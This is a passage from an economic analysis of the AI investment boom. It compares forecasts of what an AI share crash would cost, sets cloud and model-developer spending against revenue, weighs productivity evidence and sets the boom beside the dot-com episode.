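Pringle also reported that Slater put a plausible fall in technology shares at around 25 percent, using benchmarks such as past declines and average valuations. Shares would fall by about a third if they repeated the 2021–22 decline, by 19 percent if they repeated the one between December 2024 and April 2025, and by 35 percent if the sector returned to its ten-year average valuation.

In the OECD's scenario, published on 4 December 2026, share prices fall further worldwide, investors demand higher returns for taking risks, and energy prices stay high. World growth would be about 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026). The OECD's central forecast was 3.3 percent for both years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), so growth would be about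 2.6 percent in 2027 and 2.7 percent in 2028.

Bloomberg's economist Ana Galvao described a harsher scenario the same week. In her scenario, American shares fall by 20 percent, uncertainty jumps, companies pay more to borrow and investment in data centres stops for a time. World GDP is 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and American growth comes close to zero. Galvao said the loss could be larger if the trouble disrupted the banks.

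| Forecaster | Assumed shock | United States | World | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, cited January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | – | Output 0.4 percent lower | 2026 |
| IMF, April 2026 | US shares down 20 percent, technology investment cut | Output 1.5 percent lower | Output 1.2 percent lower | 2026 |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Dot-com-sized fall in shares, no cut in investment | Growth 2 points lower | – | No dates |
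| Gopinath, May 2026 | Dot-com-sized fall in shares, no cut in investment | GDP lower by 2.5 points | – | No dates |
| The Economist, late 2025 | Dot-com-sized fall in shares | Spending lower by 1.6 percent of GDP | – | No dates |
| Oxford Economics, US-centred | Technology shares and investment fall | Growth of 0.8 percent | Growth of 2.0 percent instead of 2.5 | 2026 |
| Oxford Economics, wider | As above, with share falls abroad like those of 2002 | – | Growth of 1.7 percent instead of 2.5 | 2026 |
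| OECD, December 2026 | Shares fall worldwide, riskier borrowing costs more, energy stays expensive | – | Growth 0.7 points lower, then 0.6 | 2027 and 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | US shares down 20 percent, credit tightens, data-centre investment pauses | Growth close to zero | Output 1.3 percent lower | First year |

The British asset manager Schroders assumed a longer slump. AdvisorAnalyst's *AI at the Fork in the Road* (2026) reports that in Schroders' "AI Bust" scenario, investors lose patience in late 2026 and firms cut investment for two years, as they did after the dot-com crash. Scottish Widows' *AI economic scenarios* describes the recovery as starting only in late 2028, led by consumers with some help from government spending.

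The Bank of England said in November 2025 that a correction could reduce world demand and so ease British inflation, according to The Star's *BoE's Bailey* (2025). AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reported that by July 2026 the Bank thought a fall in AI stocks could lead to a "sharp" drop in the wider stock market, especially in the United States.

### Why the estimates differ

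Most of the gap between the IMF's 0.4 percent loss and the larger estimates comes from the size of the assumed shock. The clearest evidence is a pair of runs in which the IMF and Bloomberg both assumed a 20 percent fall in American shares, tighter credit and less AI investment. The IMF estimated a world loss of 1.2 percent and Bloomberg 1.3 percent. The IMF's estimate rose from 0.4 to 1.2 percent largely because it assumed a worse shock. The IMF also included a rise in government borrowing costs, which added 0.3 points to its loss, and Bloomberg included a jump in uncertainty. Without the borrowing costs, the IMF's loss would be about 0.9 percent, so up to 0.4 points of Bloomberg's estimate could come from its model or the extra uncertainty.

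The two estimates of a dot-com-sized crash also differ mainly in how far share prices are assumed to fall. If shares are 21 percent of household wealth and a crash destroys 8 percent of that wealth, The Economist must have assumed a fall of a little under 40 percent. Gopinath assumed a fall of more than half. The two calculations produce similar losses for each percentage point that shares fall.

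Oxford Economics' figures are harder to compare with the IMF's. Its central forecast for world growth in 2026 was 2.5 percent when the IMF's was 3.1 percent, probably in part because Oxford weighted countries at market exchange rates. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy by that measure but only about 15 percent after adjusting for local prices. The same 2 percent loss of American output would therefore lower world output by 0.5 percent on the first measure and 0.3 percent on the second.

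In the OECD's numbers, growth is 0.7 points lower one year and 0.6 points lower the next, which leaves output about 1.3 percent below the forecast by 2028. That matches the first-year loss in Bloomberg's simulation. But the OECD total includes the effect of expensive energy, so only part of it can count as the cost of an AI bust.

The IMF's 0.4 percent also allows for central banks cutting interest rates. Gopinath calculated lost spending directly from lost wealth, without allowing for such cuts, so her 2 or 2.5 points are best read as the loss before any policy response.

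### Why the losses could be smaller

Share prices rarely fall by half or more. The S&P 500 has lost about half its value three times since 1970, in the bear markets that began in 1973, 2000 and 2007. If there were a one-in-twenty chance of such a crash each year, and it would cut growth by 2 percentage points, it would lower expected growth by only 0.1 points. Governments still have reason to prepare for one, as people insure their houses against fire, but it would be a poor central forecast. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, called his organisation's scenario bleak and worrying, but stressed that it was not the baseline.

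Slater thought the danger was more contained than in 2000 because technology shares looked less overvalued. The fall in early 2025 is also somewhat reassuring. Technology shares lost 19 percent on his measure, yet the American economy grew in the second quarter at its fastest pace in nearly two years, as Curran reported. By October the S&P 500 had risen 32 percent from its April low, so households had little time to feel poorer. The large estimates depend on prices staying down long enough for people to change their spending habits.

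The Economist pointed out that the recession after the dot-com crash was shallow and that many big economies avoided one altogether. It expected the Fed to have enough room to cut interest rates, and some governments to spend more. Gopinath agreed in part, saying in Atlanta that American households and banks were in better shape than before 2008, which made a banking crisis less likely. But federal debt had reached 108 percent of GDP, up from about 40 percent before the financial crisis, and she thought bond investors would resist a big stimulus. The Fed would also find it harder to cut rates if inflation had started the crash.

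Oxford Economics expects a milder outcome for 2027 than either of its scenarios. In its *2027 economic outlook*, the firm forecasts slower growth in AI investment and more volatile share prices, but says the boom need not turn into a bust.

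## The view that AI earnings and productivity will justify the spending

All the estimates of what a crash would cost assume that AI returns will disappoint. Optimists doubt that they will, and by late 2026 a year of fast-growing sales supported their view. Doubters mostly accept the sales figures but ask whether revenue can keep pace with the spending and who will end up with the profit.

People on both sides often treat three questions as one: whether AI is capable, whether the firms that use it become more productive, and whether the investors who paid for it earn the profit. The answers can differ. For example, air travel changed the world, but airlines have been poor investments for much of their history.

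### What the cloud companies spend and earn

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are among the biggest builders. Their *capital expenditure*, or spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that this was 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

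| | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 ($ billion) | Cloud revenue, third quarter ($ billion) | Growth over a year | Cloud operating income ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 220 | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | 195–205 | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 170 | 33.2 | 48% | – |
| Meta | 135–145 | – | – | – |

The optimists' best evidence is the profit that cloud businesses make by renting out computing power. Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud division, AWS, grew at its fastest rate in nearly five years. AWS's operating income, which is its profit before interest, tax and investment gains, rose by 55 percent, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Google Cloud's operating income tripled, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Together the two earned $28.9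 billion in operating income in three months, up from $15 billion a year earlier.

Microsoft does not report Azure's profit separately from the rest of the company's. In Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, revenue from Azure, its cloud platform, grew by 48 percent, and the whole company's operating income grew by 21 percent to $45.9 billion. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) gives Azure's revenue in dollars.

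These figures cover everything the cloud businesses sell, including storage and hosting for ordinary websites, so they overstate what AI earns. They also leave out any gain from AI in advertising, which matters a good deal to Meta and Google. Net profit is a worse guide, because it includes changes in the value of the companies' shareholdings. Alphabet's operating income rose by 30 percent in the quarter, but its net income fell by 24 percent. The fall was largely due to a loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, compared with a gain a year earlier.

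Demand still seems to exceed supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up", according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Jassy expects AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to grow by about 40 percent in each of the next two years. AWS also has $578 billion of unfulfilled orders, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍), published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Microsoft has $677 billion of such orders from business customers.

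Even so, the spending has grown faster than the cash coming in. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined *free cash flow*, the money left after paying for capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion the year before. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion. Microsoft did better, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening gap between companies that can pay for AI themselves and rivals that increasingly rely on capital markets.

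Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11 percent in after-hours trading when it published its results, although its cloud revenue had doubled. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes two explanations. The analyst Luke Lango thought demand was clearly there and the problem was how to pay for the expansion. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors pointed to Google's search business, whose growth had slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third, amid fears that AI was taking its customers. If Wagner is right, part of Google's new cloud profit replaces search profit that it is losing to AI.

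### OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that develop the best-known models have grown even faster than the cloud businesses, but their profits are much less secure. Williams (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.95 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that most of that came from customers who pay for what they use.

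Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, traced the loss to expensive short-term contracts for computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, the company's profit was 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent.

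OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, increased its revenue by nearly half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, puts the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay.

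| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.95 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating result without stock-based pay | About $2.5 billion profit, also without the donation charge | $10.9 billion loss |

OpenAI's growth then stopped, at least for a while. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its target. An OpenAI spokesman replied that advertising was growing rapidly and that the company was finding new business in cybersecurity.

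The $50 billion is partly a forecast, because OpenAI adds its active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company's annualised figure in October was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month before. Quarterly revenue is the safer measure, and OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue multiplied by four gives only $40 billion.

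The two developers' revenue, multiplied by four in the same way, comes to about $108 billion a year. Adding this to the cloud companies' revenue would count much of it twice, because the developers pass that money on to them. When a law firm pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, the same dollar appears in both Anthropic's and Amazon's sales.

This link also makes the cloud companies' order books less reassuring. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and Amazon and Google are among its suppliers. That is about 13 times its revenue, which is running at $68 billion a year. Spread evenly over ten years, the spending would come to almost $90 billion a year. Williams concludes that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the money. It could get there in a few years if revenue keeps growing at its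 recent pace, and it has plenty of money in the meantime. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and in November it raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public.

### What $100 billion of servers has to earn

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on AI servers. For every dollar that customers pay, it spends 40 cents on electricity, staff and other running costs. That leaves an operating margin of 60 percent before the cost of the servers. (AWS and Google Cloud report margins of 39 and 36 percent, but they have already subtracted the cost of their equipment.)

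If the servers last six years, the company has to recover $16.7 billion a year. Only 60 cents of each dollar of revenue is available for this, so it needs $27.8 billion in revenue a year (16.7 ÷ 0.6). If they last three years, it needs twice as much.

| $ billion a year, for $100 billion of servers | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the servers | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Revenue to break even, 60 percent margin | 27.8 | 55.6 |
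| Revenue to break even, 40 percent margin | 41.7 | 83.3 |
| Revenue to earn a 10 percent return, 60 percent margin | 38.3 | 67.0 |

A price war would do as much harm as a short server life. If the company cut its prices by a third and its running costs stayed the same, its margin would fall from 60 to 40 percent. Even if each extra unit of computing cost no more to supply, the company would have to sell 2.25 times as much to break even, and the same servers might not have the capacity.

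Accountants depreciate equipment by spreading its cost over its expected life, so the life they choose changes the profit that investors see. If the company's revenue is $40 billion a year, it has $24 billion left after running costs. It then reports a yearly profit of $7.3 billion on a six-year schedule or a loss of $9.3 billion on a three-year schedule, with the same customers, machines and cash.

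The danger is that the depreciation schedule proves too long. If the servers were worthless after three years, the company would have reported $22 billion of profit by then but would still have them on its books at $50 billion, which it would have to write off at once. Its reported profits would have been too high while investors were deciding how much the company was worth.

Alphabet assumes a useful life of six years for its servers and networking equipment. That would be too long if unused equipment quickly became obsolete in a bust, as the IMF warned. For now the evidence favours the six-year estimate. Anthropic pays considerably more for computing on short contracts than on long ones, which suggests that capacity is scarce, and in a shortage customers will use even older chips. But this evidence comes from a boom, and if demand fell, customers would presumably drop the oldest and least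 efficient machines first.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the extra revenue that the four companies' 2026 spending requires. About 65 percent of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment and 35 percent on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the other companies split their money similarly and the buildings last 20 years, an outlay of $730 billion requires about $153 billion of extra revenue a year with servers that last six years, or about $285 billion with servers that last three.

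AWS, Google Cloud and Azure together took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, an increase of $157 billion at a yearly rate. That growth is about enough to cover one year's spending if the chips last six years, but well short if they last three. The comparison is loose because part of Amazon's spending goes on robots and satellites, Meta earns its money from advertising, and most of the equipment that companies bought in 2026 had yet to earn a full year's revenue. Still, it explains why reasonable people can disagree about the same results. The companies will need another revenue increase at least as large to pay for what they build in 2027.

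### Capable models and productive firms

AI is capable and has so far kept improving. In 2026 models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Capability does not guarantee sales, though. GPT-6.2 was among the strongest models on the market, yet *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) linked it to the company's slower revenue growth. Economists also have to measure separately how much more a firm produces after buying AI, because a model's capability does not show this.

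The clearest gains come from narrow, repetitive work. In *Generative AI at Work*, published in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer service agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most.

Results for programmers have been less consistent. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well. They took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they thought it had sped them up. METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and saw signs that AI saved time, but so many developers refused to work without AI that METR no longer trusted its measurements. Their refusal is also some evidence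 that the tools had improved.

Saving time on a task also may not improve a company's financial results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official pay records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the economists found no measurable change in workers' earnings or hours.

Studies of whole firms are more relevant to the IMF's warning. In a 2026 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues compared more than 12,000 European firms. Successful firms are more likely to adopt AI, which would make it look more useful than it is, so the economists used adoption rates among similar American firms to isolate its effect. They estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 percent on average, with no loss of jobs in the short run. Medium-sized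 and large firms gained the most.

*Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

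The two findings can both be true. A manager may not notice an average gain of 4 percent amid ordinary changes in sales and staffing, and many firms that "use AI" have only a few employees trying a chatbot. The research covers models much weaker than those of late 2026, so I expect later studies to find larger gains, though firms usually take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

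### What AI could add to economic growth

The IMF estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, depending on how fast firms adopt it and how well countries prepare.

The estimate by Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is near the bottom of the range. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in 2025, he estimated that AI would take over or assist 4.6 percent of work within ten years, with an average saving of about 14.4 percent on that work. He multiplied the two figures to get a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

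The most debatable figure is Acemoglu's estimate that AI could be used profitably in 4.6 percent of work. He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 percent of work, then assumed that using it would be profitable for less than a quarter of that. If it became profitable for the full 20 percent, the same formula would give a gain of 2.9 percent over ten years, or a little under 0.3 points a year. AI's progress in 2026 makes his 4.6 percent look too low, though it is weaker evidence about the average saving.

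Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a similar formula in 2024 but read the evidence more generously, and their median estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year. When they instead compared AI with electricity and the computer revolution, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points. OECD economists estimated in 2025 that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain. Goldman Sachs had suggested about 1.5 points for the United States in 2023.

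| Estimate | Percentage points a year | What grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 | US total factor productivity |
| IMF | 0.1–0.8 | World output |
| Aghion and Bunel, by tasks | About 0.7 | Total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel, by historical comparison | 0.8–1.3 | Productivity |
| OECD economists | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity in countries with high AI use |
| Goldman Sachs | About 1.5 | US labour productivity |

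The rows measure somewhat different things. Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so it normally grows faster than total factor productivity. A world figure should be lower than an American one, since many countries will adopt AI later.

The width of the IMF's range matters a great deal to investors. If the four companies kept spending $730 billion a year indefinitely, their yearly depreciation would eventually equal their yearly spending, whatever the life of the chips. At a 60 percent margin, they would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue a year to cover it. Extra growth of 0.1 points a year for ten years would make the world economy about 1 percent larger, a gain of about $1.2 trillion at today's size, and the AI industry would have to collect almost all of it. At 0.8 points a year, the gain would be about $10 trillion, and the industry would need to collect only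 an eighth of it.

AI companies can also take revenue from older businesses, such as software firms, without making the economy larger. Their investors could then profit even if growth disappointed, although those who also owned shares in the older firms would lose some of what they gained.

### Who keeps the profit

Many economists expect AI to raise productivity but also expect AI shares to fall. Three days before Gourinchas's warning, the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists Perceive Relative Resilience but Remain Concerned about Asset Prices* (2026) reported that 52 percent of the chief economists surveyed expected AI-related US shares to decline over the next year, while 40 percent expected them to rise. Roughly four in five expected productivity gains within two years in the United States and China.

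The survey records opinions, and chief economists are not especially good at predicting share prices. A majority of 52 percent is also too slim to call a consensus. More of them, 74 percent, expected that a sharp fall would spread across the world economy.

Competition could produce the combination they expect. Nolan reported that, according to Anthropic's filing, lower prices for new models and contract discounts cost the company about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. That is small compared with an increase of more than $5 billion, but rivals were cutting prices too. Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading models to exist within two or three years, with most companies using several of them. This would benefit customers and Amazon, which rents out computing for many models, but it would make it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to raise prices.

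Prices may already be falling fast. 鲍 reports that the largest American companies spent almost seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers. Meanwhile, the number of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, grew almost 17-fold across all customers. If the large companies' usage grew at the same rate, they paid about 60 percent less per token.

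Profits can hold up as tokens get cheaper, because developers are also making their models cheaper to run. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse uses a lot of computing now but should become more than ten times as efficient within a year. Efficiency helps the companies that own the data centres only if usage rises enough to offset it. If a model needs a tenth of the computing and customers use it five times as much, demand for chips falls by half. So far usage has grown fast enough to keep the data centres busy.

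The optimists' best reply to fears of a price war is that a few cloud companies own the computing power, and new competitors would need tens of billions of dollars to match them. The cloud companies' profits have grown over a year in which model prices fell. On the present evidence, their shareholders are more likely to earn a return than investors in a model developer whose losses exceed its revenue.

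### What a bust would leave behind

Some optimists accept that investors may lose money but think society would still gain. At a conference in Turin in October 2025, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the AI boom an "industrial bubble" and compared it with the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, when many companies failed but some of their drugs saved lives. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s had a similar result, with investors losing fortunes on lines that passengers used for generations.

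A bankruptcy can even make the equipment more useful by making it cheaper. If a new owner bought the $100 billion of servers for $30 billion when they had three years of life left, it could break even on revenue of $16.7 billion a year. It could then charge less than the first owner could afford to, and firms that had found AI too expensive might adopt it.

Railways last much longer than chips, which weakens the comparison. If the four companies divided their 2026 spending as Alphabet does, about $255 billion would go on buildings and other long-lived assets, and about $475 billion on equipment that lasts six years at most. In a long slump, much of that equipment would become obsolete before demand recovered. The data centres would remain, along with what engineers had learned about building models.

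Any useful assets left after a crash would also do little for the world economy that year, because households would still have lost wealth and chip factories would still have lost orders. The argument applies to the following decade, so it does not contradict the IMF's warning about 2026.

### What a shortfall would look like

Slowing revenue growth at the cloud companies would be better evidence of a shortfall than falling share prices, which are a weak sign because they can drop for reasons unrelated to AI. If the yearly increase in revenue fell well below $150 billion while capital expenditure stayed above $700 billion, the spending would no longer pay for itself, even if chips last six years.

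The price of computing could give an earlier signal. Anthropic now pays extra for short-term capacity. If short contracts became cheaper than long ones, suppliers would probably have more servers than their customers needed. Large write-offs, or a decision by Alphabet to shorten its six-year depreciation schedule, would confirm that the equipment was losing value faster than companies had assumed in their accounts.

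Alphabet has contracted to buy $924 billion of capacity, equipment and other supplies in future years, so it could not simply stop spending if its customers did. A developer that asked to delay or reduce its commitments would weaken the order books that cloud companies cite as proof of demand. OpenAI's two months of flat revenue are a warning about that company, but the concern would be broader if Anthropic's revenue also stopped growing.

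The executives in the February survey expected a productivity gain of 1.4 percent by early 2029, a forecast that firms' later reports can test. If most firms still reported no effect by then, after several more generations of models, it would be hard to argue that the technology was still too new.

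## How the AI boom compares with the dot-com boom

Investors in the late 1990s were right that the internet would transform the economy, but those who bought American shares at the peak lost about half their money within three years. Gourinchas compared the AI boom with that episode in his foreword to the IMF's October 2025 World Economic Outlook, *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025). He wrote that in both booms, optimism about a new technology pushed up share prices, set off a wave of investment and led shareholders to spend more. He added that profits often fall short of high expectations when a technology of this kind arrives. *‘It was the internet then, it is AI now’* (Rugaber, 2025) quotes the shorter version of this comparison that he gave reporters.

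He did not expect a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis. In an interview that Carrier Management (2025) republished from Reuters, he said a dot-com-style bust was possible but less likely to bring down the wider financial system, because technology companies were paying for the boom with their own cash. By January he was more worried about borrowing, though he still thought American shares were much less overvalued than in 2000.

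### The dot-com boom and crash

From about 1995, American firms spent heavily on computers, software and networks. By 2000, investment had risen by 1.2 percent of GDP, according to IMF data in the Reuters interview. Telecommunications companies raised yearly capital spending from $47 billion to $121 billion over the same five years. They built far more than customers needed, and in 2002 customers were using less than 3 percent of the country's fibre-optic lines.

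The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, rose more than fivefold between mid-1995 and its peak in March 2000. It then fell 78 percent by October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. The broader S&P 500 fell 49 percent. The losses spread slowly. In 2000, a version of the S&P 500 that gives every company the same weight rose, because most companies outside technology were still doing well.

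Cisco, which made equipment for the internet, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, when it was valued at well over 100 times its expected yearly profit. It survived the crash and became much larger and more profitable, but its share price did not return to its 2000 peak until December 2025.

The 2001 US recession was shallow and consisted mainly of a fall in investment. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, puts it between March and November 2001. US growth fell from about 4 percent in 2000 to 1 percent in 2001. After inflation, business investment fell by about 2 percent in 2001 and 7 percent in 2002, but consumer spending kept rising by about 2.5 percent a year.

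World growth dropped from 4.8 percent to 2.5 percent. S&P Global's *Bubble Trouble?* (2025) stresses that the damage varied widely between countries and types of spending. Chip exporters did badly in 2001, when worldwide chip sales fell by about a third and Taiwan's economy shrank for the first time in decades.

The share crash caused only part of the slowdown of 2.3 percentage points. The Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates, oil had become more expensive, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 hurt travel and confidence. The full slowdown, which is an upper limit on the crash's effect on the world economy that year, is nearly six times the 0.4 percent loss that Gourinchas cited for a moderate correction.

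### The two booms side by side

| Measure | Dot-com boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| IT investment as a share of US GDP | Peaked in 2000 | Broadly similar in January 2026, probably higher by late 2026 |
| Rise in investment, as a share of US GDP | 1.2 points, 1995–2000 | Less than 0.4 points, 2022 to autumn 2025 (AI-related only) |
| S&P 500 price divided by expected profit | About 25 in March 2000 | About 23 in autumn 2025 |
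| S&P 500 price divided by ten-year average profit | About 44 at the peak | 39–40 in November 2025 |
| Overvaluation of US shares, IMF estimate | About twice the present level | About 10 percent in autumn 2025 |
| Profits | Small or none at many internet companies | Large at the chip makers and cloud companies, heavy losses at OpenAI |
| Information technology sector's share of the S&P 500 | Similar | 35 percent in autumn 2025 |
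| US market capitalisation as a share of GDP | About 180 percent at the peak, 132 percent in 2001 | 226 percent in January 2026 |

### Investment has caught up

As of October 2025, AI-related investment had grown only a third as much, relative to the economy, as IT investment did in the late 1990s, which was one of the more reassuring differences between the two booms. In January 2026 the IMF still described the rise as more gradual than in the dot-com boom, although AI investment had accelerated in 2025.

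That difference has probably disappeared. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $96 billion more than a year earlier. At a yearly rate, that increase equals about 1.2 percent of US GDP. Relative to the economy, IT investment by all American firms rose by the same amount over the five years from 1995 to 2000.

The two figures measure slightly different things. Some of the new data centres are abroad, and statisticians count the buildings separately from the computers inside them. But even if only half the increase counted as American IT investment, it would add 0.6 percentage points to the share of GDP in a single year.

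At the IMF press conference in January, Gourinchas said that IT investment was at an all-time high as a share of US output. That was most likely wrong at the time, and the written claim that the share was the highest since 2001 was safer. He may have been thinking of investment in dollars, which was certainly at a record. But if the share was already close to its 2000 peak in January, another half a percentage point would probably have carried it past that peak by the autumn.

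The telecommunications companies spent $121 billion in 2000, about 1.2 percent of US GDP. The four technology companies plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026, about 2.3 percent of GDP. But cloud companies still had more orders than they could serve in late 2026, whereas most of the fibre-optic cable lay unused when the telecommunications boom ended.

### Share prices and profits

The *price-earnings ratio* is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. At a ratio of 20, an investor pays $20 for each dollar of yearly profit. Analysts often use the forward ratio, which is based on the profit they expect over the next 12 months. For the S&P 500, the forward ratio was about 25 in March 2000 and about 23 in autumn 2025. Only about 4 percent of readings since 1990 had been higher than the autumn 2025 figure, according to the IMF's October 2025 *Global Financial Stability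 Report*.

The Shiller ratio, named after the economist Robert Shiller, instead divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2025) put it at 39 to 40 in November 2025. The record is about 44, set around the start of 2000. EconoFact also puts the ratio close to its dot-com peak and attributes the rise to the seven largest technology companies.

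The Shiller ratio makes fast-growing companies look expensive because it uses their average profit over the past ten years. Suppose a company is worth $4 billion and its annual profit has risen steadily from $50 million to $150 million over that time. Its average profit is $100 million, so its Shiller ratio is 40, but the ratio to its current profit is only about 27. The forward ratio uses the profit that analysts expect, so it makes companies look cheap if the expected growth never comes. Analysts were much too hopeful in 2000, and the profits that S&P 500 companies reported fell by about half in 2001.

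Today's profits are the main reason to think AI shares are less overpriced than internet shares were. The large cloud companies' profits rose again in 2026, although OpenAI still loses more than it takes in.

However, the boom itself creates some of these profits. Suppose a chip maker sells $100 billion of chips that cost it $30 billion to make. It reports the $70 billion profit immediately, but the cloud company that buys the chips spreads their cost over six years, so it subtracts only $16.7 billion from its profit in the first year. Together the two companies report $53 billion of additional profit before anyone has paid to use the chips. If the cloud company stopped buying, the chip maker would lose its $70 billion profit, while the cloud company would still have to subtract $16.7 billion a year for the chips it already owned. A price-earnings ratio calculated in a boom therefore makes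 shares look safer than they are, because profits would fall along with investment. Customers' investment inflated Cisco's profits in the same way during the dot-com boom.

Interest rates better support the view that 2025 was less extreme. In March 2000 shares traded at a forward price-earnings ratio of 25, which means they earned 4 percent of their price a year. US government bonds paid about 4 percent above inflation, so investors got almost no reward for the extra risk of owning shares. In autumn 2025 shares earned about 4.3 percent and bonds paid a little under 2 percent above inflation, which left a reward of about 2.5 percentage points.

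That reward was still low by past standards. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which used data to 23 April, described its own estimate of the reward as well below normal and the price-earnings ratio as in the upper part of its historical range. Bond yields then rose, and *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an IMF blog post from October, warned that higher yields could lower the value of AI-related assets. If inflation-adjusted bond yields rose by one percentage point and investors still wanted a reward of 2.5 points, the forward ratio would have to fall from 23 to about 19, which would cut share prices by nearly a fifth even without bad news about AI.

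According to the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026), the war interrupted a rally supported by rising profits and technology spending. By October 2026, 金融界 reported, the IMF thought that profits at the core AI companies had eased the pressure on their valuations.

### How the IMF estimates overvaluation

In January the IMF estimated that American shares were overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com boom. Adrian and Gourinchas did not describe the method, but the October 2025 stability report explains the model that IMF staff use.

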